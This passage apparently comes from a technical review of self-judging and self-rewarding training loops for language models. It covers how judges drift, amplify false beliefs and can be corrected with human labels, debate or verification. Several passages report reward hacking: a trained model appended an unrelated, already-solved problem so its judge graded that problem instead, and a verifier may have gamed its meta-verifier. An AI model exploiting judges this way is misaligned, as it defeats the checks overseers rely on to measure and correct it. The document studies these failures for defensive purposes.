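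The damage is hard to undo by filtering. A better judge introduced after the third round could only select correct answers that the target still gives, which by then would be about 1 in 27 of its answers to these questions. In real training, the decline would be slower and less regular, because one round doesn't reproduce the accepted answers exactly and facts learned on one question can correct an answer to another.

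A similar split occurs in practice. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) compares how the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a 30-billion-parameter judge rank the small model's solutions to problems it always solves. The two rankings had a weak positive correlation on long sums (0.19) and a weak negative one on the GSM8K math problems (−0.2).

Training results differed in the same way. With a method that learns from the whole ranking, the model's accuracy rose from 10.6% to 21.2% on the sums and fell from 67.8% to 55.4% on GSM8K. Random rankings lowered the GSM8K score only to 64.6%, so the self-judge's rankings were worse than random ones. But when Hiss and colleagues trained with DPO on the same judge's preferences, the score rose slightly, to 69.3%. The experiment shows that a self-judge can help on one task and mislead on another. It doesn't directly test for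 false beliefs, because all the ranked solutions were correct and there was only one round.

### Self-rewarding models, round by round

Yuan and colleagues ran an early experiment with repeated self-judging in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example responses and 1,630 example judgments. The resulting model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5, and DPO trained it to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest. The updated model did the judging in the next round. Iteration 1 in the table is the model before any self-judged training:

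| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| Average response length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model won more comparisons after each round and became a slightly better judge, although it received no new examples of judging. In a small blind comparison, three of the researchers also preferred the later versions. But its score on Natural Questions, where the model has to supply the fact itself, fell by 3.6 points over the two rounds.

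That decline is one of the few published measurements of factual accuracy by round, but it doesn't establish that false claims became entrenched. The model's scores on grade-school math and commonsense reasoning also fell, while its MMLU score didn't change. Yuan and colleagues note that their training prompts had little to do with these benchmarks, and compare the result to the "alignment tax", a loss of other skills that researchers had already seen in RLHF. A drift toward longer answers could also lower a score that depends on short, exact ones. To separate these explanations, someone would have to check whether the later models gave the same wrong answers more consistently or gave a wider variety of them.

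The scoring instructions did little to reward accuracy. They awarded one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and a fluent false answer could earn most of those points. Responses also grew longer. If false claims made up the same share of the text, a response 2.3 times as long would contain 2.3 times as many of them.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports only three iterations, and its gains hadn't levelled off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran four rounds with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a rule that favors shorter responses when scores are close. With ordinary self-rewarding, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% after successive rounds, so it had nearly stopped rising by the fourth. On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, the score fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the last round, well within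 the margin of error.

The paper's own method also trains the judge. The same model acts as a "meta-judge", which compares two judgments of one response and picks the more accurate one. DPO then trains the model to write judgments like the chosen one. This version reached 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 after four rounds and was still improving.

Training a judge on its own preferences also changed its standard. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% a round later. The judge learned from those choices, and its average score for a fixed set of prompts rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge also became much more likely to favor whichever judgment came first. The developers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say this position bias was an obstacle to further improvement in the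 third.

Like self-preference, this leniency mostly cancels out in preference training, at least until most responses get the same top score. Xu and colleagues' loop uses yes-or-no verdicts, so the judge would find fault with fewer and fewer responses, and the target would learn to imitate the responses it accepts, including their false claims.

Later work has tried to make self-judging more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge its reasoning one step at a time, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the judge is a slowly changing average of the model's recent versions. The paper argues that this judge becomes more reliable each round, because only improvements that persist across many batches of training affect the average. Averaging should protect the judge from passing noise, but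 it would preserve a false belief that also persists across batches.

### When the model's consensus is the judge

Some methods use no outside judgments. With majority voting, the model answers a problem many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Others reward the model for being confident. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that both approaches strengthen the model's existing preferences without adding new knowledge. This helps as long as the model tends to be more confident when it is correct. In the paper's experiments, every method of this kind improved the model at first and eventually made it worse.

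Majority voting works surprisingly well at the start of training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem: one wrong answer three times, the correct answer once, and six other wrong answers once each. The majority label is wrong, but the six other wrong answers still get no reward, so six of the ten rewards are correct. If training then makes the common wrong answer appear nine times and the correct answer once, all ten rewards are wrong.

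Reward accuracy does fall during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, it dropped from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps in one run, while the reward kept rising. In another study, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. Updating the judge along with the target doesn't clearly prevent this. In one experiment with confidence rewards, the model began exploiting a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while an updated scorer held up for all 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, updated scorers collapsed too.

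A model trained on its own majority vote can also lose a correct answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the problems that a small Llama model got wrong at the end of training. Early on, the correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time. By the last third of training, it almost never did. Some of that decline is expected, because only problems that ended with a wrong answer were included. It is more telling that the correct answer rarely won again once a wrong one had replaced it.

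Average scores didn't reveal these losses. Gupta and Joshi report that across three models in the same study, training made the models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gain it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy on a first attempt stayed flat or rose. The models presumably became more consistent on problems they already solved most of the time, as with the 90% of ordinary questions in the invented example.

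A trained self-judge should do better than a majority vote because it has learned from thousands of outside judgments and can reject the target's most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* leaves general self-rewarding methods like Yuan and colleagues' out of its analysis, so its results don't imply that Xu and colleagues' loop would collapse. They do show what can go wrong as a judge comes to depend only on the target's existing predictions.

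### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a mathematical argument that repeated rounds can rescue a model from a poor start. In their version of the loop, the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is the log-probability that the current model gives it:

*r*(*y* | *x*) = log π(*y* | *x*)

In each round, the model samples *n* pairs of responses. A method similar to DPO then trains it toward the responses with the higher reward, while keeping it close to its previous version.

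If training solved this problem exactly, the new probabilities would be the old ones raised to a power above 1 and rescaled to add up to 1. With a power of 2 and two possible answers that start at 60% and 40%, the more likely answer rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The false answers under the changing judge in the earlier table have the same figures, because accepting answers that match the model's own latest attempt has the same effect.

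Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model with a "policy condition number", κ₀. This is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is 50% on every prompt, κ₀ is 2, and if it is 1%, κ₀ is 100. They count training as failed on a prompt if the updated model gives its own most likely response a probability of 50% or less.

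For a single round, they prove that every self-rewarding method has some hard case where the failure rate is at least on the order of

√(κ₀ log|Π| / *n*)

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. Leaving out the logarithm and other constants, a κ₀ of 100 gives a failure rate of about 32% with 1,000 pairs and 10% with 10,000. An unsure model may therefore need a lot of data before one round reliably makes it sure of anything.

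For *T* rounds, they prove an upper limit on a similar failure rate. It is proportional to

(1/√*n*) · [1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2)]

where *c* is the lowest probability the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as *T* grows, so a poor start matters less and less. With *c* = 0.01, κ₀ = 50 and *n* = 10,000, that term falls from 7.1 after one round to 0.64 after three.

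The overall guarantee improves much less. In the same example, the term 1/√*c* stays at 10, so the sum in brackets only falls from 17.1 to 10.6. Because *c* also covers the starting model, κ₀ can never be larger than 1/*c*, so extra rounds can at most halve the sum. A poor start still weakens the guarantee however many rounds follow, because a model that begins very unsure on some prompts has a low *c*.

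More importantly for hallucination, the theorem concerns the probability of the model's own favorite response, whether or not that response is correct. A model that wrongly traces the name "Wyoming" to a Dakota word with 99% confidence counts as a success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. That claims more than the proof shows, because the proof only limits how unsure the model can remain, and a model can become sure by amplifying a bias.

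### When more rounds help

As with a single round, the case for repeated self-judging is strongest where the model can check an answer by a procedure. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also reports that self-verification, which relies on the generation-verification gap, produced steady improvement without the later decline. Even majority voting can be safe on small, specialized sets of problems. In one case Gupta and Joshi cite, it raised a math model's score on a competition exam from 12.9% to 40.2%. Yuan and colleagues' judge also improved as its model did, which is consistent with good judgments and good responses reinforcing each other.

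Those results are less reassuring about facts that the model can only recall. Even for these facts, Yuan and colleagues' scores on Natural Questions and Atmakuru and Goyal's multiple-choice tests so far show effects of only a few percentage points. A sudden collapse in factual accuracy after two or three rounds therefore seems unlikely. A slow loss on particular subjects is more plausible, and benchmarks that average over many subjects would be slow to show it.

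A frozen self-judge like Xu and colleagues' would pass on corrections as well as errors. Each round would probably make the target model more likely to answer correctly where GPT-4's judgments had corrected a false belief, but it could also make the model more confident in false beliefs that those judgments hadn't addressed.

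## What keeps a self-judge's errors in check?

Small amounts of outside information do the most to limit a self-judge's errors. Experts can check a sample of the judge's critiques, and human labels can reveal a consistent bias. Repeated votes by the same judge require no outside information, but they only remove mistakes that the judge makes some of the time. Correcting a false belief that the judge shares with the model it is judging generally takes a person, a reference answer or a different model without that false belief.

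### Grading the critique as well as the score

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model both to write mathematical proofs and to judge them. Their judge, which they call a verifier, lists the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score. A rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching them:

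score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

This reward does not depend on the list of faults. Suppose a proof omits one case and the experts score it 0.5. A verifier that also scores it 0.5 gets the full reward, even if it reports a division by zero that isn't in the proof. As with Con-J's explanations, an accuracy test would not detect this error.

Shao and colleagues therefore had the experts grade the verifier's critiques too. They trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades by checking whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a critique citing the imaginary division by zero now received no reward. On held-out proofs, the critiques' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate.

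The verifier was trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that gave those grades, so some of the rise could be reward hacking. Experts could settle this by grading a few hundred critiques from before and after that training, without knowing which were which.

The model that wrote the proofs had a related problem. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. If the verifier is right about the proof, the rewards work out as follows:

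| Proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct, with sound reasons | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, naming the real faults | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

A model that can't prove the theorem still benefits from admitting that it can't. In each round, the proof writer started as a copy of that round's verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model trained to both write and verify proofs. The system therefore closely resembles the self-judging loop, but with far more expert input at the start.

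### Labels without experts

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyzes the same proof *n* times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it *m* times, and a majority of those checks must confirm it.
3. If at least *k* confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
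4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to the experts or out of the dataset.

This procedure can catch a fault that only a minority of analyses notice, which a simple majority vote would miss. Suppose *n* is 16 and *k* is 2. Each analysis has a 20% chance of finding the fault in a flawed proof, and the meta-verifier always confirms it. On a correct proof, each analysis has a 0.5% chance of inventing a fault that the meta-verifier wrongly confirms. The labels then come out like this:

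| | Labeled flawed | Labeled correct | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Correct proof | 0.3% | 92% | 7% |

The procedure saves experts' time but uses a lot of compute. If four of the 16 analyses report faults and the meta-verifier checks each one eight times, a single label takes 48 model calls. The figures in the table also depend on the analyses being independent. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of gap, all 16 analyses will miss it, and the flawed proof will enter the training data labeled as correct.

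In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

The contest results are firmer evidence because experts graded the final proofs. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analyzed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and reached gold-medal level there and on China's 2024 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified real faults in its own proof. But Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the meta-verifier, so it isn't clear how much checking the critiques helped.

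### Why proofs may be a favorable case

A proof contains the evidence needed to judge it, and confirming a gap is easier once someone has pointed to it.

The false claim that "Wyoming" comes from a Dakota word has no reasoning steps to check. Even if one of the verifier's analyses correctly labels it false, a meta-verifier made from a model that has learned the claim as true may well reject that analysis. A meta-verifier for factual claims would need a search tool or a reference text.

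Developers can also test whether a critique improves the answer. For mathematics, *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic for a correct verdict and for feedback that leads to a better answer. This should discourage both invented faults and vague complaints, but it requires generating a revision for each critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) applies a similar reward to open-ended tasks, where a judge gives 1 if the revision is better than the original, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. Because these tasks have no answer key, the judge's biases affect the reward. If it is biased toward long answers, critiques that ask for more detail will look helpful.

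### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Adding some human labels to a large set of biased AI labels does little to reduce the bias, because the AI labels outnumber them. Using the human labels to measure the bias and then subtracting it works better. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer summary in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 similar pairs, the judge picks the longer summary 69% of the time and people pick it 54% of the time. The judge's rate is 15 points too high, so the corrected rate for the full set is 55%.

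Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this subtraction into DPO:

corrected loss = loss on AI labels − (loss on AI labels − loss on human labels)

The first term covers all AI-labeled pairs. The part in brackets uses only pairs with both human and AI labels to estimate how much the judge's bias distorts the loss. The method also gives more weight to human-labeled pairs that resemble the target's responses.

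To test it, Xia and colleagues gave three judges known biases and made 20% of the labels trustworthy. The table shows how often the trained model's response beat a comparison response:

| Task and bias | Mixed labels | Corrected | All labels trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, favors the first response | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, favors the longer one | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
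| Dialogue, favors text the judge finds likely | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap to fully trustworthy labels. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the gain on dialogue is about as large as the margin of error.

These tests used other models in place of people. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trustworthy labels for summaries and dialogue and also judged which answers won. With only 5% trustworthy labels (about 740 pairs), the correction still gained 2.4 points on summaries when Haiku was the judge. When the judge was a GPT model that had no part in the training, the gain was 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

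This method suits a bias that affects many labels, such as a preference for length. It won't reliably find a false belief that affects one response in a thousand, because 740 labels will often contain no example of it. It also corrects only preferences, so a developer who trains on written critiques would need another method.

### How many human labels can a judge replace?

A developer also needs human labels to measure whether the target has improved. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far a judge can reduce that number when the developer corrects its bias in the best possible way. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of human labels needed for the same precision shrinks to

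*n* × (1 − ρ²)

where *n* is the number needed without a judge and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number. If an evaluation needs 1,000 human labels, such a judge can't bring it below 500.

A self-judge starts out as capable as its target, so this limit will often apply. Training could make its verdicts more accurate than the target's answers, but the reduction in labels needed may still be small. The strict self-judge in the earlier invented example agreed with GPT-4 on 81% of responses, of which 71% were good. Its ρ² is 0.28, so it would reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to about 720. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, judges rarely cut the number by more than half, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

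The theorem means that a developer can't replace most of the human checking with a self-judge's scores when evaluating a model. It doesn't limit what a target model can learn from a judge's labels.

High agreement doesn't make those scores safe to use alone, either. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time could, in the worst case, rate one version of the target 10 points too high and the next 10 points too low. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can rank better models below worse ones. If a frozen self-judge accepts Dakota as the origin and the target learns the right one, the judge will mark the target's corrected answer wrong.

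### What people would have to check

Reviewers who read only a self-judge's critiques will find invented faults but miss the flawed responses it accepted without comment. A periodic review therefore needs random samples of both accepted and faulted responses from the current target model. For the faulted ones, reviewers should also check whether the critique identifies a real fault.

Reviewers need fresh samples each round because the judge's acceptance rate can rise for two reasons. If the judge accepts a share *a* of good responses and a share *b* of flawed ones, its overall acceptance rate *A* gives the share of good responses:

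share good = (*A* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose the judge approves 90% of good responses (*a* = 0.9), 60% of flawed ones (*b* = 0.6) and 81% of all responses (*A* = 0.81). Then 70% of the responses are good. If *A* rises to 0.87 in the next round while *a* and *b* stay the same, the share of good responses has risen to 90%. But if *b* has risen to 0.8 because the target model has learned to get more flawed responses past the judge, the share is still 70%.

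*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate of a model's quality and lets them differ between parts of the data. Measuring the rates separately for each subject could show where a self-judge accepts flawed answers more often than good ones. The main drawback is that each subject needs its own sample.

If the developer only wants to know whether a new version is worse than the old one, reviewers can skip the cases where the versions agree, since these don't affect the difference. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) lets a judge choose which disagreements people check, as long as each one has some minimum chance of being chosen. A bad judge can then waste some of the reviewers' time without making the result invalid. But reviewers who skip agreements will miss any false claim that both versions repeat.

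A review for false claims could give every accepted response at least a minimum chance of being checked. Suppose the judge accepts 1,000 responses but is unsure about 100 of them. Reviewers check those 100 and find false claims in 20. They also check a random 90 of the other 900 and find false claims in nine, which suggests that about 90 of the 900 contain them. The estimated total is 110. If the reviewers had checked only the responses the judge was unsure about, they would have found 20 and missed an estimated 90.

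### Removing doubtful labels

Developers can also leave doubtful labels out of the training data. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. In some, six reward models voted on whether each label was wrong, and in others GPT-4o decided alone. The developer then either removed the suspect pairs or flipped their labels. These are the average scores that a separate reward model gave to Llama3-8B after training with DPO:

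| Dataset | No cleaning | Six-model majority, removed | Six-model majority, flipped | GPT-4o, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

Removing suspect labels usually worked better than flipping them, although there were exceptions with other ways of finding those labels. This would be surprising if swapped labels were the only problem, because flipping should help more than removing when more than half of the suspect labels are wrong, and keeping them should be best when fewer than half are wrong. Yeh and Li attribute the result to many suspect pairs having a different problem, such as a vague prompt or two harmful responses, so that a model learns nothing useful from either label.

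When they removed only the pairs that all six reward models voted against, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 3.27, far below the score with no cleaning. Removing a smaller set of especially doubtful labels shouldn't lower the score that much, so variation between training runs may account for some of the differences in their results.

Removing some of a self-judge's labels leaves fewer training examples. Where the removal rate was adjustable, Yeh and Li generally got the best results by removing 20% to 30% of the data. A developer can replace the removed labels by having the self-judge evaluate more responses.

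### Many votes from one judge

Voting also works with a single judge. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each step of a mathematical solution 16 times and took the majority verdict. On 788 steps that the researchers had labeled themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

If the 16 checks had been independent and each had a 76% chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. It was actually right 89% of the time, which suggests that the model misjudged some steps consistently. Voting removed most of the random errors but not these recurring ones, and it took 16 times as much computation as a single check.

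Rahman and colleagues also tried a setup close to self-judging, in which Qwen2.5-14B wrote the solutions, checked them without an answer key, and then learned to judge from the resulting labels. Voting raised the trained judge's score on a public error-finding test from 61.8 to 65.1, and from 63.9 to 67.5 when a 32-billion-parameter model did the checking.

In reinforcement learning, a judge trained on the larger model's votes also raised a smaller mathematics model's average accuracy from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on the correct final answers. But when Rahman and colleagues rewarded the model for agreeing with its own majority answer, training collapsed after 150 steps and the model produced identical wrong answers.

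Voting on the training labels didn't protect the judge from exploitation either. Without strict format rules, the target learned to add an unrelated problem that it had already solved to its answers. The judge then evaluated that problem instead and gave full marks. Meanwhile, the target's test accuracy fell to almost zero. A simple format check fixed this, but someone had to notice the exploit first.

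Using different models as judges should remove more errors than repeating one model, because some of their errors differ, but the benefit is limited because they share many others. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) illustrates the same limit with a biased judge used to find the best items in a set. Choosing comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found only from 0.50 to 0.51, unless the method also modeled the bias. An outside panel also brings back the cost and privacy problems that led the developer to use a self-judge.

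### A critic to help the judge

In a debate, one model defends an answer and another can challenge it before a judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with judges weaker than the models they judged. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that had written the answer. The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers:

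| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. In the three successful cases, debate reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 points and barely changed false rejections. False acceptances matter most when a target gets better at writing convincing wrong answers.

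Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. The share of its correct verdicts that showed it working through the problem fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

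The first critique produced almost all of the gain, so a developer can skip the later rounds of argument and run debate with fairly little compute. A self-judge may not benefit from debate, though, because a critic that is another copy of the target probably has no advantage over the judge, as in the gpt-oss pair. A critic from a stronger model could help, but it would require at least one outside call per response. The experiments measured only the accuracy of the labels and didn't train a target on them.

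### Judges trained on checkable tasks

Reliable labels are easy to get in mathematics and code. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used known solutions to train a judge from the same base model as the solver. A small model compared each attempt with the correct solution and wrote a critique, and the researchers kept only the critiques that reached the right verdict. They trained the judge to imitate these critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

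When most of the attempts were wrong, the judge learned to label every attempt false. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong attempts fixed this, and the same balancing might help a self-judge trained on mostly "perfect" judgments. Compared with a majority vote, giving more weight to answers the judge scored higher raised accuracy from 61.8% to 63.0% at 7 billion parameters and from 55.7% to 58.2% at 1.5 billion. At the smaller size, a judge trained only by imitation reached 55.5%, slightly below the majority vote.

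A developer can also train the judge to answer a question before evaluating a given answer to it. *PhyCritic* (2026) does this for questions about the physical world with images or video. Without the reward for solving the question correctly, the judge's score fell from 68.0 to 65.8 on the paper's own benchmark and from 57.3 to 56.5 on a more general one. This training directly addresses the judge's lack of knowledge, but only for questions with known answers.

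Judges of everyday work have fewer known outcomes to learn from. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trains a judge of coding agents partly on whether developers merged the code and whether it survived later changes. Only 6% of the examples had a label for merging, and 4% had one for survival. The judge also learned to predict 24 descriptive features, which were available for every example. Real outcomes are hard for the model being judged to fake, but they arrive late and depend on more than the quality of the response.

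Developers would like to train a judge on checkable tasks and then use it on open-ended ones. The judge might learn habits that transfer, such as working through a claim before accepting it, but it wouldn't learn unrelated facts, such as where the name "Wyoming" comes from. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond code and logic. They write that attempts to improve AI feedback in other areas often bring back human experts to write criteria and select data, and they cite the report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model as an example.

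A direct test would train one self-judge on general judgments and another on the same judgments plus mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. People would then check both judges' verdicts on the target model's factual claims, including some that the target consistently gets wrong. If the second judge caught more of the scattered errors but none of the consistent ones, the added training would have improved how it evaluates claims without correcting the false information it relies on.
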